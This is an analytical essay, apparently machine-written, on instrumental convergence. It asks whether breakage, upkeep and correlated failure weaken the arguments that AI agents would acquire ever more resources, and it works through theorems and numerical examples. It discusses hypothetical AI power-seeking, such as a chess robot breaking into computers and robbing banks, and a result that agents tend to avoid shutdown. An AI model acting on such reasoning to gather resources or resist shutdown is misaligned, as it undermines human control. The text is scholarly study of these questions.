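# Random breakage, correlated failure and the risk of holding many resources

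## The claim that more resources never hurt, and the objection from breakage

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as winning chess games or calculating digits of pi. An intermediate goal is a means to a final goal. The thesis comes from writing on artificial intelligence, where gathering resources causes most of the worry because humans need matter and energy too.

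An agent's holdings are everything it controls and can use for its goals, including machines, energy, money, data and even copies of itself. These things break and need upkeep. Arguments that capable agents will gather more and more of them mostly assume loss-free holdings, meaning that whatever an agent acquires stays intact and takes no resources to keep. How much of the conclusion still holds without that assumption depends on how things break and what the agent wants.

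The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a short presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and says that having more of them helps an agent do better at almost any goal. His usual example is a chess robot. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so a robot that cares only about winning has a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

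Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects the same robot to harden itself physically and to store its data redundantly, with error detection. Because damage is usually local, he expects it also to scatter its data and its copies across different places, so that losing any one copy matters less. He treats protection against breakage as a task on which the agent spends resources, but does not ask whether the task gets harder as the agent's resources grow.

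The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording: some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He thinks a superintelligence with no rivals would keep acquiring resources even after it had enough computers to run its mind. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including backup systems and perimeter defences. Acquiring more would also take little effort. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spaceship that repairs and copies itself, it can colonise much of the observable universe with a single successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to harvest resources elsewhere, to build computers for planning and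 ever stronger defences around the planet.

Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot easily acquire resources or that face rivals of similar power. These exceptions concern the difficulty of acquiring resources. He discusses the burden of keeping things elsewhere in the same paper, in relation to knowledge. An agent might prefer to know less if storage and processing take a lot of resources, and might even delete parts of its own goals that it is unlikely to need. He does not extend this point to matter and energy, and he assumes that his probes repair themselves.

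Both accounts rest on the idea that an extra resource doesn't take away any options. An agent with one more machine can still do everything it could do before, by leaving the machine alone, and perhaps something new as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this informal case into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They write that "resources can only lead to more freedom of action" and conclude that resources are "never detrimental".

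The claim that more never hurts is close to undeniable when it is about options. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states it for lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, its best lottery is at least as good as the other's. Tarsney calls the connection between options and resources "a bit more tenuous", because it takes a good deal of idealization to suppose that generic resources help with any end whatever. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, grants that cost-free abilities are never a disadvantage, but says this is true "just in virtue of the meaning of 'cost-free'".

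The claim that more resources never hurt therefore depends heavily on the phrase "by leaving the machine alone". This phrase assumes free disposal, which means that the agent can drop an unwanted resource without losing anything and before it does harm. A machine that catches fire while its owner ignores it does not meet that condition.

### Neyer's objection

Mark Neyer challenged roughly this part of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), an essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, presents the essay as an amateur's challenge and identifies three simplifications in their model. In the model, the agent knows everything about the universe, the agent is separate from the resources it uses (a real machine would consist of them), and the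 resources never decay.

Neyer concedes that each simplification is harmless on its own. The model can treat ignorance as a shortage of information, which is one more resource. An agent built out of its own resources is in no special danger if those resources last forever. If resources decay but the agent sees everything, decay at most slows growth, because the agent notices each failure at once and allows for it. The problem arises when all three simplifications are false together, because parts then fail without the agent knowing which ones, and the faulty part may be one that it uses to find out.

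Neyer proposes replacing the original model with one in which every resource has some random chance, each turn, of breaking or working incorrectly. The agent itself becomes a network of dependencies: its reasoning depends on processors and memory chips, which depend on cables and power equipment. Its map of the world is also physical, and the sensors that update it can fail. In Neyer's example, a probe's gas sensor fails after a few weeks, but the agent still trusts the readings and plans a large extraction project at an empty hole in the ground. The extra resource has left the agent worse off, and free disposal doesn't help, because an agent discards a broken sensor only if it knows the sensor is broken.

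A second danger in the essay is that an agent taking things apart for their materials may misjudge where it ends and everything else begins. It may dismantle something it depends on, such as a power plant, or pass up resources that it could safely have used. Neyer argues that the knowledge needed to avoid these mistakes becomes harder to get as the agent grows bigger and more complicated, which limits how far any agent can safely scale itself up. More holdings mean "more things to monitor and maintain".

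It is hard to dispute that upkeep and monitoring use resources and that the original model leaves this out. But Neyer also argues that an advanced AI might turn out "extremely gentle" for fear of killing itself by accident. That conclusion requires the burden of upkeep and monitoring to grow faster than the agent's capacity to handle it. An agent with twice as many machines has twice as many repairs to do, but it also has twice as many machines to do them with. The essay gives no rates or calculations that would settle which grows faster, and its conclusions about copies of the agent and human supply chains also depend on this missing step.

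### Acquiring and holding

The dispute is easier to follow if one distinguishes acquiring a resource from holding it. To acquire a resource, an agent spends money or effort around the time it buys or steals it, and may run risks such as getting caught. For as long as the agent holds the resource, it must provide power and space, inspect and repair it, and bear the risk that it will break or harm whatever is nearby. Either burden can be large when the other is small. Gold is expensive to buy but cheap to keep, for example, while an abandoned chemical plant might be free to take but ruinously expensive to own.

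With Bostrom's probes, an agent needs almost nothing to acquire more resources. This is a good answer to the objection that expansion takes too much, but not to Neyer's objection, which is about what happens after the resources are acquired. If anything, easy acquisition makes holding more important, because the ongoing work of maintaining resources is then the main thing that could give an agent a reason to stop.

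### A hundred machines

Take an agent that owns 100 machines. Each one that works through the year produces one unit of whatever the agent wants, and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking early in the year and producing nothing. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

The expected value of a gamble is its average outcome, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Here it is 100 × 0.95, or 95 working machines, and the expected loss is 5. Whether the machines break separately or all at once affects the spread of outcomes but not the expected value. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in machines. If the machines fail independently, so that one failure makes no other more likely, the variance is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 and the standard deviation is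 about 2.2. In roughly 97 years out of 100, the agent will have between 91 and 99 machines working. The chance of losing all of them is less than one in 10^130.

Now suppose that every machine runs the same software, and that a single defect, with a 5 percent chance of appearing in any year, stops them all. Engineers call a single event or defect like this a common cause. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent machines have a correlation of 0, while these have a correlation of 1 because they all work or all fail together. The agent still expects 95 working machines, but the variance rises from 4.75 to 475, the standard deviation is nearly 22 machines, and total loss now happens about once in twenty years.

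Whether the agent minds depends on its utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Omohundro defends this in his talk by pointing out that an agent with incoherent preferences can keep losing resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments that any well-optimized agent must maximize expected utility, but adopts the theory as the usual account of instrumental rationality. He notes that it doesn't restrict what the agent wants for its own sake.

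The claim also places no restriction on the agent's attitude to risky holdings. An agent is risk-neutral in resources if it values a gamble over them at the average outcome, whatever the spread. Each further working machine adds the same utility for such an agent, so the separate failures and the shared defect are equally bad. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, which happens when each further machine adds less utility than the one before.

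Suppose a risk-averse agent's utility is the square root of the number of working machines. With the shared defect, its expected utility is 0.95 × √100 = 9.5, so it finds the gamble exactly as good as having 90.25 machines for certain. This number is the gamble's certainty equivalent. With independent failures, the certainty equivalent is about 94.99. Both agents maximize expected utility, but the risk-averse agent would give up nearly five machines to remove the correlation, while the risk-neutral agent would give up none.

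Suppose this agent is offered a 101st machine for free, so that the only question is whether to hold it. If the new machine fails independently 5 percent of the time, like the others, the agent expects 95.95 working machines instead of 95. The expected loss rises from 5 machines to 5.05, which is still 5 percent of the total. Because the loss stays proportional, neither the risk-neutral nor the risk-averse agent has any reason to refuse the machine, so random breakage alone is not enough to support Neyer's conclusion.

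Crowding might be a reason to decline more resources. Suppose an agent with 100 machines is given one more, and the added strain on the cooling raises the failure rate for all 101 from 5 to 6 percent. The agent then expects 94.94 working machines instead of 95, so it would have done better to decline the gift. Loss of this kind is superlinear, meaning that the fraction lost rises as holdings grow. We would therefore first need to know how a real agent's expected loss grows with its holdings, which is a question about engineering more than about rationality.

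When failures are correlated, a new machine that shares the old ones' defect still does no harm, because in the bad year the agent has nothing with or without it. But it can be worth less than a machine that fails independently, depending on the agent's attitude to risk. For the square-root agent whose 100 machines all work or all fail together, a 101st that fails independently adds about twice as much expected utility as one with the same defect. The risk-neutral agent values the two equally.

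A broken part can also cause spreading damage, which is harm to other holdings or to the agent itself. Suppose that one in five of the new machine's failures is a fire that destroys the other hundred machines. The chance of a fire is then 1 percent, and a fire would destroy an average of 95 working machines, so the expected loss is 0.95 machines. This equals the expected gain from adding the new machine. If the chance of fire were any higher, even a risk-neutral agent should turn the machine down.

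All of this assumes that breakage is permanent, but much of it is not. An agent that can repair any machine within an hour is barely affected by a 5 percent failure rate, and one that keeps spares can withstand many of the failures it cannot repair. What it can repair depends on whether its repair equipment has also broken, and on whether the agent can tell.

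## Where the theorems assume that holdings are safe and free to keep

In the model behind Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems, a resource that the agent isn't using doesn't change. One line of the mathematics guarantees this. If we replace that line with one that lets resources break, we can see which of their conclusions depend on holdings being safe.

### Regions, resources and lunches

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls their construction the Regional Allocation Model. It divides the universe into a finite number of separate regions, each of which is always in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent picks an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state, without any randomness. The agent cares only about the final outcome, which it values by giving each region's final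 state a number and adding the numbers.

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it assigns some of them to regions and may leave the rest idle. What it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there, and each action returns a set of resources. The set may be smaller than what went in, if the action burned fuel, or larger, if the action built something. One action, HALT, needs no resources at all, so the agent can always do nothing. The pool then changes by this rule, where ∪ joins two sets into one:

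next pool = (current pool − everything assigned) ∪ everything returned

The bracket contains the assumption of loss-free holdings, because any resource the agent leaves idle is certain to be back in the pool at the next step and needs no upkeep. Resources disappear only when an action uses them up, and the agent knows in advance which actions do so. The bracket also provides free disposal, because idle resources have no effect on any region, so an agent that regrets acquiring something can leave it idle permanently.

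Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when such an agent will take resources from a region whose state it doesn't care about. They have in mind the region where humans live. Their central notion is a "cheap lunch", a course of action within one region that returns at least as much as it borrows at every step, and more at some step. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later, although their definition is stricter because it requires the return at every step. A free lunch borrows nothing. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere if it borrows only what those plans don't need.

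Under Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region and has a best plan that is compatible with a cheap lunch there, then at least one best plan takes extra resources from the region. The agent might be equally happy with a plan that takes nothing, so the theorem shows only that taking is never a mistake. In the proof, borrowed items return to the agent's pool and idle items never leave it, so an agent that takes the lunch always has at least what it would have had otherwise and can carry out the rest of its plan unchanged.

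Let u be the most the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking anything from this one. By Theorem 2, if the lunch supplies what the agent needs for a plan worth more than u, every best plan takes resources from this region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region by up to Δu, in which case the plan must be worth more than u + Δu.

The remark that resources are "never detrimental" comes just before these theorems and informally summarizes why they work. It is true in the model because the bracket makes any surplus harmless and free to keep.

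### Letting the resources break

Suppose that each resource, idle or busy, survives each step with probability 1 − q, and that the agent sees what has broken before it acts again. A fixed list of actions no longer works as a plan, because a drill needed for the fourth action may break during the third. The agent needs a contingent plan, which specifies what to do with each possible set of surviving resources. It can always make one, because HALT requires no resources.

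Free lunches are as good as before, because the agent risks nothing and gains an extra item, which may or may not last. Cheap lunches are also safe as long as a resource is no more likely to break while borrowed than while idle. Anything that fails during the lunch would have failed anyway, so whatever breaks, the agent still has at least what it would have had without the lunch.

But using things normally wears them out, which causes trouble for Theorem 1. Take an agent that owns two drills and will need one of them at the next step. If drills never break, the second adds nothing to its plan, so the agent can use it for a cheap lunch without hurting the plan. If each drill has a 5 percent chance of breaking in the meantime, the second drill raises the chance of having a working one from 95 percent to 99.75 percent. Now suppose the lunch consists of drilling for ore, and the strain raises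 the second drill's chance of breaking to 25 percent. The chance of having a working drill then falls by one percentage point, to 98.75 percent, and the agent should skip the lunch if the ore is worth less to it than that lost percentage point.

Theorem 2 depends heavily on what happens to the agent if a plan fails. Suppose the agent can get a utility of 10 without touching the region, and 14 with a plan that needs one resource from the region to last for k steps. The resource lasts with probability (1 − q)^k. If the agent can go back to its old plan after a failure and still get 10, the attempt is worth more than 10 on average unless failure is certain, so the theorem's conclusion stands.

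If the attempt commits the agent, so that failure leaves it with only 5, the agent needs a chance of success above 5/9, or about 56 percent. At q = 0.05, a plan that relies on a single resource meets this threshold for up to 11 steps, while a plan that needs ten such resources all working meets it for only one. Theorem 3 sets a higher threshold for an agent that also cares about the region, so breakage is more likely to make that agent leave the region alone.

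Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. The agent wants 1s in the regions it values. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere, every best plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region the agent doesn't care about. If stored energy has a 5 percent chance of leaking away at each step, the agent should burn each bit just before it needs the energy. It then needs about 1.05 burns per flip instead of one, and it still has no reason to spare the region.

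### A resource whose worst fate is to vanish

The reasoning about free lunches doesn't depend on regions or on this model. Suppose someone offers an agent a free resource that needs no upkeep, harms nothing when it breaks, and can be ignored. The worst that can happen to the resource is that it vanishes. Let N be the number of the agent's other resources that turn out to work, and let X be 1 if the new one works and 0 if it doesn't.

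N + X is never smaller than N. So for any utility function u that rises with the number of working resources, u(N + X) is at least as large as u(N) in every outcome. Its average is therefore also at least as large, and strictly larger if the new resource has any chance of working, so the agent should take the resource.

This argument doesn't depend on how steeply utility rises or whether it levels off, so both risk-averse and risk-neutral agents should accept the new resource. It would also hold if breakages weren't independent, even if the new resource were certain to fail whenever the old ones did. A machine that breaks 99 times out of 100 is still worth having if it is safe and free to keep.

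Decision theorists call this relation statewise dominance, which means that one option is at least as good as another however things turn out, and better in at least one case. The argument therefore covers agents that don't maximize expected utility, as long as they never choose a dominated option.

An agent that builds its plans around the new resource can still end up worse off than one that refused it. But it could have accepted the resource and ignored it, so it would rely on the resource only if it preferred that gamble.

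Neyer's broken gas sensor seems to be a counterexample, because a sensor that gives false readings is worse than one that vanishes. Whether the sensor makes the agent worse off on average depends on what the agent believes about it. Tarsney points out that free information never removes an option, since an agent can always act the same way whatever it learns. This is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

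Suppose that drilling gains 10 if there is gas and loses 10 if there isn't, and that the chance of gas is 40 percent. Without a sensor, the agent doesn't drill and gets 0. With a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time, it drills only when the reading is positive and gains 3 on average. If the sensor has decayed until it is right only half the time, an agent that knows this ignores it and gets 0. An agent that still believes the sensor is right 90 percent of the time loses 1 on average. So the danger that Neyer describes is real, but it comes from misjudging how reliable a part is. An agent that knows the true failure rates can allow for faults that it cannot detect.

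### How breakage makes a resource harmful

Breakage can make a free resource harmful only if the holder cannot accept it and then ignore it without loss. This can happen when upkeep is unavoidable, when damage spreads, or when there is no free disposal. The threshold at which each of these makes the resource harmful is easy to work out for a machine that produces one unit a year and has a 5 percent chance of breaking before it produces anything, so it adds 0.95 units on average.

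Upkeep is unavoidable if the agent has to provide it whether or not it uses the machine. A risk-neutral agent should refuse the machine if guarding, cooling and inspecting it would take more than 0.95 units a year. Breakage both lowers the machine's average output and makes much of the inspection necessary.

When damage can spread, the new machine can reduce N, the number of other machines that work, so N + X may be smaller than N would have been without it. The machine that starts a fire in one failure out of five was exactly at the threshold for an agent with a hundred others. How fast this danger grows with the size of the holdings is a separate question.

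The assumption of free disposal fails if, for example, the agent has to pay to have a broken machine taken away. The expected disposal cost is 5 percent of the bill, so a risk-neutral agent should refuse the machine only if the bill exceeds 19 units, or 19 years of output. Few machines cost nearly that much to scrap, though a nuclear reactor might.

An agent that could discard any resource instantly, for free and before it did harm, would avoid all of these problems. It would drop a machine as soon as the upkeep stopped being worthwhile, and drop a dangerous one just before it caught fire. Real agents rarely know which machine is about to catch fire. When accepting a resource can make some outcomes worse, dominance no longer determines whether the agent should accept it, and the choice depends on the probabilities and the agent's attitude to risk.

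Having more can also hurt for reasons unrelated to breakage. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mentions that a larger set of options takes longer to think about and may make people who have less resentful.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out conditions for the claim that having more options never hurts. It compares two sets of policies, or complete rules for behaviour, where the larger set contains the smaller. The environment, objective and history must be the same in both cases, and the old policies must keep their values and remain available at no extra cost. Under these conditions, the best expected value in the larger set cannot be lower than in the smaller one, though it may be no higher. A trained system may still make poor use of its new options.

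Breakage alone violates none of these conditions, because an expected value already averages over what might break. Unavoidable upkeep and disposal bills violate the condition about extra cost. Damage that spreads violates the condition that old policies keep their values, because carrying on as before is worth less when there is a fire hazard in the room. Sienicki and Sienicki are thinking mainly of acquisition, which can take time, change the environment and provoke a response from others.

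### Theorems that allow for chance

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) use Markov decision processes, in which each action in each state leads to a probability distribution over next states. This model can include random breakage without alteration. Their worked example is deterministic, but they state that their theorems also apply to random environments. They measure an agent's power in a state roughly by how much reward it could go on to collect if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every state.

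Turner and colleagues compare two actions by what the agent could do after each. Every policy produces a pattern of visits, which records how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with earlier visits counting for more. The options after action A "contain a copy" of the options after action B if swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns every pattern available after B into one available after A. Under some further conditions, A then tends to be optimal. This means that when the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour A over B as favour B over A.

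Random transitions make a copy hard to find because the probabilities must match exactly. Suppose going left gives the agent a machine with a 5 percent chance of failing, while going right gives it a choice between two machines. If their failure rates are 5 and 6 percent, the options on the right contain a copy of the option on the left. If the rates are 4 and 6 percent, there is no copy and the theorem doesn't apply, even though the agent still has more choice on the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" cases to future work.

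Permanent breakage is a bigger problem for their result about shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state they could stay in for ever, provided that they could be sure of reaching another such state instead. Being switched off is one such state, so these agents tend to avoid it. But if an agent has some chance of breaking down at every step, and nobody can repair it, it cannot stay in working order for ever or be certain of reaching any particular final state before it breaks. The condition then fails, and the result no longer implies that the agent tends to avoid shutdown. The agent may have other reasons to keep running, especially if it cares more about the near future.

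Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting options is a good guide to behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most shuffled reward functions favour going there. Accepting this conclusion would give us an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then the number of states was never the right thing to count. This objection seems strong to me. It also applies to holdings, since a warehouse with a different broken machine every day passes through many states that hardly differ for most purposes.

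### Rankings of power

Tarsney doesn't need to assume symmetrical environments because he looks directly at which lotteries an agent can choose. His decision trees include chance nodes, where luck determines the next branch, so he can model a resource that may break by attaching a chance node to it. He defines four ways one situation can give an agent more power than another.

Under the first definition, inclusion, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Interiority also requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can improve on any lottery in the smaller set, whatever its goals. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power by inclusion, and almost certain to choose the one with more power by interiority.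 His other two definitions apply the same tests after relabelling the outcomes, and they support weaker predictions.

A resource that can fail only by vanishing passes the same tests as a resource that never breaks. It meets inclusion because the agent can still get every old lottery by ignoring it. For interiority, suppose that a working resource would let the agent improve on any old lottery by a certain margin. A resource that works with probability 1 − q lets the agent improve by 1 − q times that margin, which is smaller but still an improvement in every direction. This argument is weakest where it assumes that a working resource helps with every possible goal. Tarsney's caveat about generic resources applies to that assumption, because most things an agent could hold are useful for only some purposes.

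A resource that can do damage is harder to rank, because an agent that accepts it loses some of the safe lotteries it had before. Tarsney considers an agent that can either stay in its current position or take a gamble that leads to a bad outcome with probability p and to a more powerful position otherwise. If the current position is worth 0.7, the more powerful one 0.8 and the bad outcome 0, the agent should gamble if p is below 12.5 percent. When the new position is more powerful by interiority, any agent with real preferences will take the gamble if p is small enough, but how small depends on what the agent wants.

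Tarsney also proves that if we know nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict their choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of about 0.11. Hazardous holdings may divide agents in a similar way, because an agent that is already content has more to lose from a fire.

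The predictions are firmer for agents that could obtain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has to rely on machines cannot have that certainty, because machines can break. Tarsney expects absolute power to be unattainable in practice anyway, but shows that coming close to it is nearly as attractive.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would probably do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In an earlier draft of the paper, Gallow finds that when the agent has several options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An option's expected utility is an average over the ways the world might turn out. If the option could lead to many different worlds, the agent's likes and dislikes tend to cancel out, and the average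 is middling. If it almost certainly leads to one world, the average is more likely to be extreme, and so more likely to be the highest or the lowest.

To measure how little an option leaves to chance, Gallow squares the probability of each possible world, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A guaranteed outcome scores 1. A hundred machines that share a single defect with a 5 percent chance of appearing score about 0.95, while a hundred that fail independently score about 0.007, because many different combinations of machines might break. Even if only the number of working machines matters, the independent machines score only about 0.36. Yet their total output is much easier to predict. The measure ignores how far apart the outcomes are, so we shouldn't mistake this bias for risk aversion.

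Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. In the comments on the draft, a reader objected that in a realistic setting most agents with random desires would gain resources or technology early and use the extra power later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. There are more power-seeking plans, because early power opens up more choices later, but these plans are also less predictable. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter added that almost all of the best plans could begin with improving technology, even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred.

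An agent can prefer having more choices later without preferring to stay intact. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A random agent that makes a plan and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger, because many more plans begin that way.

Gallow also proves that in a straight choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Under the dominance result, every agent that prefers more should accept a free resource whose only risk is that it may vanish. The two results are compatible because the dominance result assumes that the agent values resources only for what it can do with them, while Gallow's agent may care about the choice itself. An agent that dislikes owning machines, for example, would rather refuse one than accept it and ignore it.

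Even then, an agent that would accept something for free might not make an effort to get it. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims but for most people isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue these things. The third and strongest is that those agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

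The same gap exists for an agent without scruples. Suppose it needs just one working machine, and each machine has an independent 5 percent chance of failing. The first machine gives it a 95 percent chance of success. The second adds 4.75 percentage points, the third about 0.24 and the fourth about 0.01. The agent should never refuse a free machine if the worst that can happen is losing it, but almost any price or upkeep would be too much for the fourth.

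## When expected loss grows in proportion to holdings

Suppose every machine an agent owns has the same chance, δ, of breaking in any year, regardless of its age or what happens to the others. On average, the agent then loses a fraction δ of its machines each year. How the number of machines changes over time also depends on how the agent gets new ones.

If a fixed number, a, arrives every year, holdings follow this rule:

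next year's holdings = (1 − δ) × this year's holdings + a

Holdings settle at a/δ, where the yearly loss equals the inflow. With 100 new machines a year (a) and a 5 percent yearly loss (δ), they settle at 2,000, because 5 percent of 2,000 is 100. The gap between current holdings and 2,000 shrinks by 5 percent a year, so an agent that starts with nothing has 1,000 machines after about 13.5 years and 1,800 after about 45.

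An agent that reaches this ceiling still has reason to keep acquiring machines, because if it stopped, it would have only about 1,200 left ten years later. It could raise the ceiling to 4,000 either by buying 200 machines a year or by cutting the annual loss to 2.5 percent.

Holdings have no ceiling if machines build more machines. If they do so at a yearly rate g, holdings multiply by 1 + g − δ each year, so they grow if g exceeds δ and shrink toward zero if δ exceeds g. With g at 8 percent and δ at 5 percent, holdings grow by 3 percent a year. After a century the agent has about 19 times as many machines as it started with, compared with about 2,200 times if nothing broke. Breakage of this kind would only delay Bostrom's self-copying probes, as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail.

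### Depreciation

Economists use nearly the same equation to estimate a country's stock of buildings, equipment and software. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2023), in *Sensitivity of capital and MFP measurement to asset depreciation patterns*, give the version that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis applies to most types of asset:

stock at year's end = (1 − δ) × stock a year earlier + (1 − δ/2) × investment

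New assets are in use for only half of their first year on average, so they lose half the usual fraction in that year. With the figures above, the stock settles at 1,950 instead of 2,000.

The δ in this equation measures lost value, which includes both the retirement of old assets and the fall in an asset's price as its remaining life gets shorter. Dror Poleg, who publishes charts of US economic data, calculates that depreciation in 2024 was 2.8 percent of the stock of business structures, 13.7 percent of equipment and 24.4 percent of intellectual property, which includes software. At those rates, investing one dollar a year would sustain about $36 of structures, $7 of equipment or $4 of intellectual property. Depreciation is a poor guide to how often things break, because software doesn't wear out but belongs to the category with the highest rate.

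The evidence that assets lose a constant fraction of their value is also weaker than the equation's wide use might suggest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US depreciation rates for structures and equipment rest on research from the 1980s, and newer Canadian studies found faster rates, especially for structures. Pionnier and his co-authors calculate that using other rich countries' rates would shrink the estimated US capital stock by up to a third. The Bureau of Economic Analysis makes an exception for computers, applying a different pattern.

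In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, proportional loss does lead to a ceiling on capital. A country invests a fixed share of its output, and each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Suppose output is the square root of capital, the country invests 20 percent of it, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Investment then equals loss at 16 units of capital. The ceiling requires both loss and diminishing returns. If nothing wore out, capital would keep growing, though ever more slowly. Without diminishing returns, it could grow at a steady g − δ, like the machines that build machines.

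### Whether to add one more machine

A machine that produces one unit in each year it survives, with a 5 percent yearly chance of breaking, has an expected lifetime output of 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 19 units. If upkeep takes half a unit at the start of every year in which the machine is still intact, the expected upkeep is 10 units, because there are 20 such years on average. The machine is therefore worth 9 units to a risk-neutral agent that doesn't mind waiting.

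This calculation doesn't depend on how many machines the agent already owns. If machines cost less than 9 units, the agent should buy the millionth as readily as the first, and if they cost more, it shouldn't buy any. Repair work doesn't change this as long as it also grows in proportion to the number of machines. If one machine can look after 20 others, about one machine in 21 does repairs, whether the agent owns a hundred or a million.

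The result depends on each machine producing as much as the last. In the example with square-root output, an agent that wants the most output left after replacing losses should hold 100 units of capital. The 101st unit adds about 0.05 units of output a year, and replacing what it loses to wear takes the same amount. So when returns diminish, proportional breakage can give an agent a best amount of capital to hold. Even then, the agent could accept a 101st unit as a gift and not replace it as it wears out.

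### Why large holdings are more predictable

If n machines fail independently, the expected number of losses is nδ and the standard deviation is √(nδ(1 − δ)). The standard deviation as a fraction of the expected loss is therefore √((1 − δ)/(nδ)), which shrinks as n grows. For the agent with 100 machines and a 5 percent loss rate, the standard deviation of 2.2 is 44 percent of the expected loss. With 10,000 machines, the agent expects to lose 500, with a standard deviation of about 22, or 4.4 percent. By the law of large numbers, the fraction lost tends to be closer to δ when there are more machines. A large holder can therefore budget for breakage almost as a regular expense, and needs fewer spares in proportion to its holdings.

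A larger group of self-copying machines is also less likely to die out by bad luck. Suppose each machine makes copies at random moments, at an average rate of 8 percent a year, and breaks at a rate of 5 percent. By a standard result, the chance that a group of n machines and all its descendants eventually die out is (5/8)ⁿ, which is 62.5 percent for one machine but less than 1 percent for ten. An agent that relied on one such machine would be most vulnerable at the start and would have good reason to acquire more.

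All of this assumes that machines fail independently, which real machines often don't. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published daily records of its hard drives since 2013. Backblaze (2026) reported an annual failure rate of 1.24 percent for the first quarter of 2026. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports a rate of 1.73 percent for the second quarter, with 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives. If the drives had failed independently at the earlier rate, there would have been about 1,076 failures, give or take 33. A gap this wide means that something affecting many drives at once had changed.

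### Parts that age

A constant failure rate implies that an old machine that still works is as good as a new one. Engineers describe departures from this with the hazard rate, the rate at which parts fail once they have survived to a given age. The textbook pattern is the "bathtub curve", in which the hazard is high at first because of manufacturing defects, then low and steady, then high again as parts wear out.

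Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, tested such patterns on 504,624 of Backblaze's drives, of which 31,881 failed. Dividing their failure counts by the time that drives spent at each age gives these rates (a drive-year is one drive running for one year):

| Age of drive | Failures per 100 drive-years |
|---|---|
| First 3 days | 29 |
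| Days 4 to 30 | 2.2 |
| Day 92 to 1 year | 1.0 |
| 2 to 3 years | 1.5 |
| 4 to 5 years | 1.9 |
| 6 to 7 years | 2.7 |
| 8 to 9 years | 1.8 |

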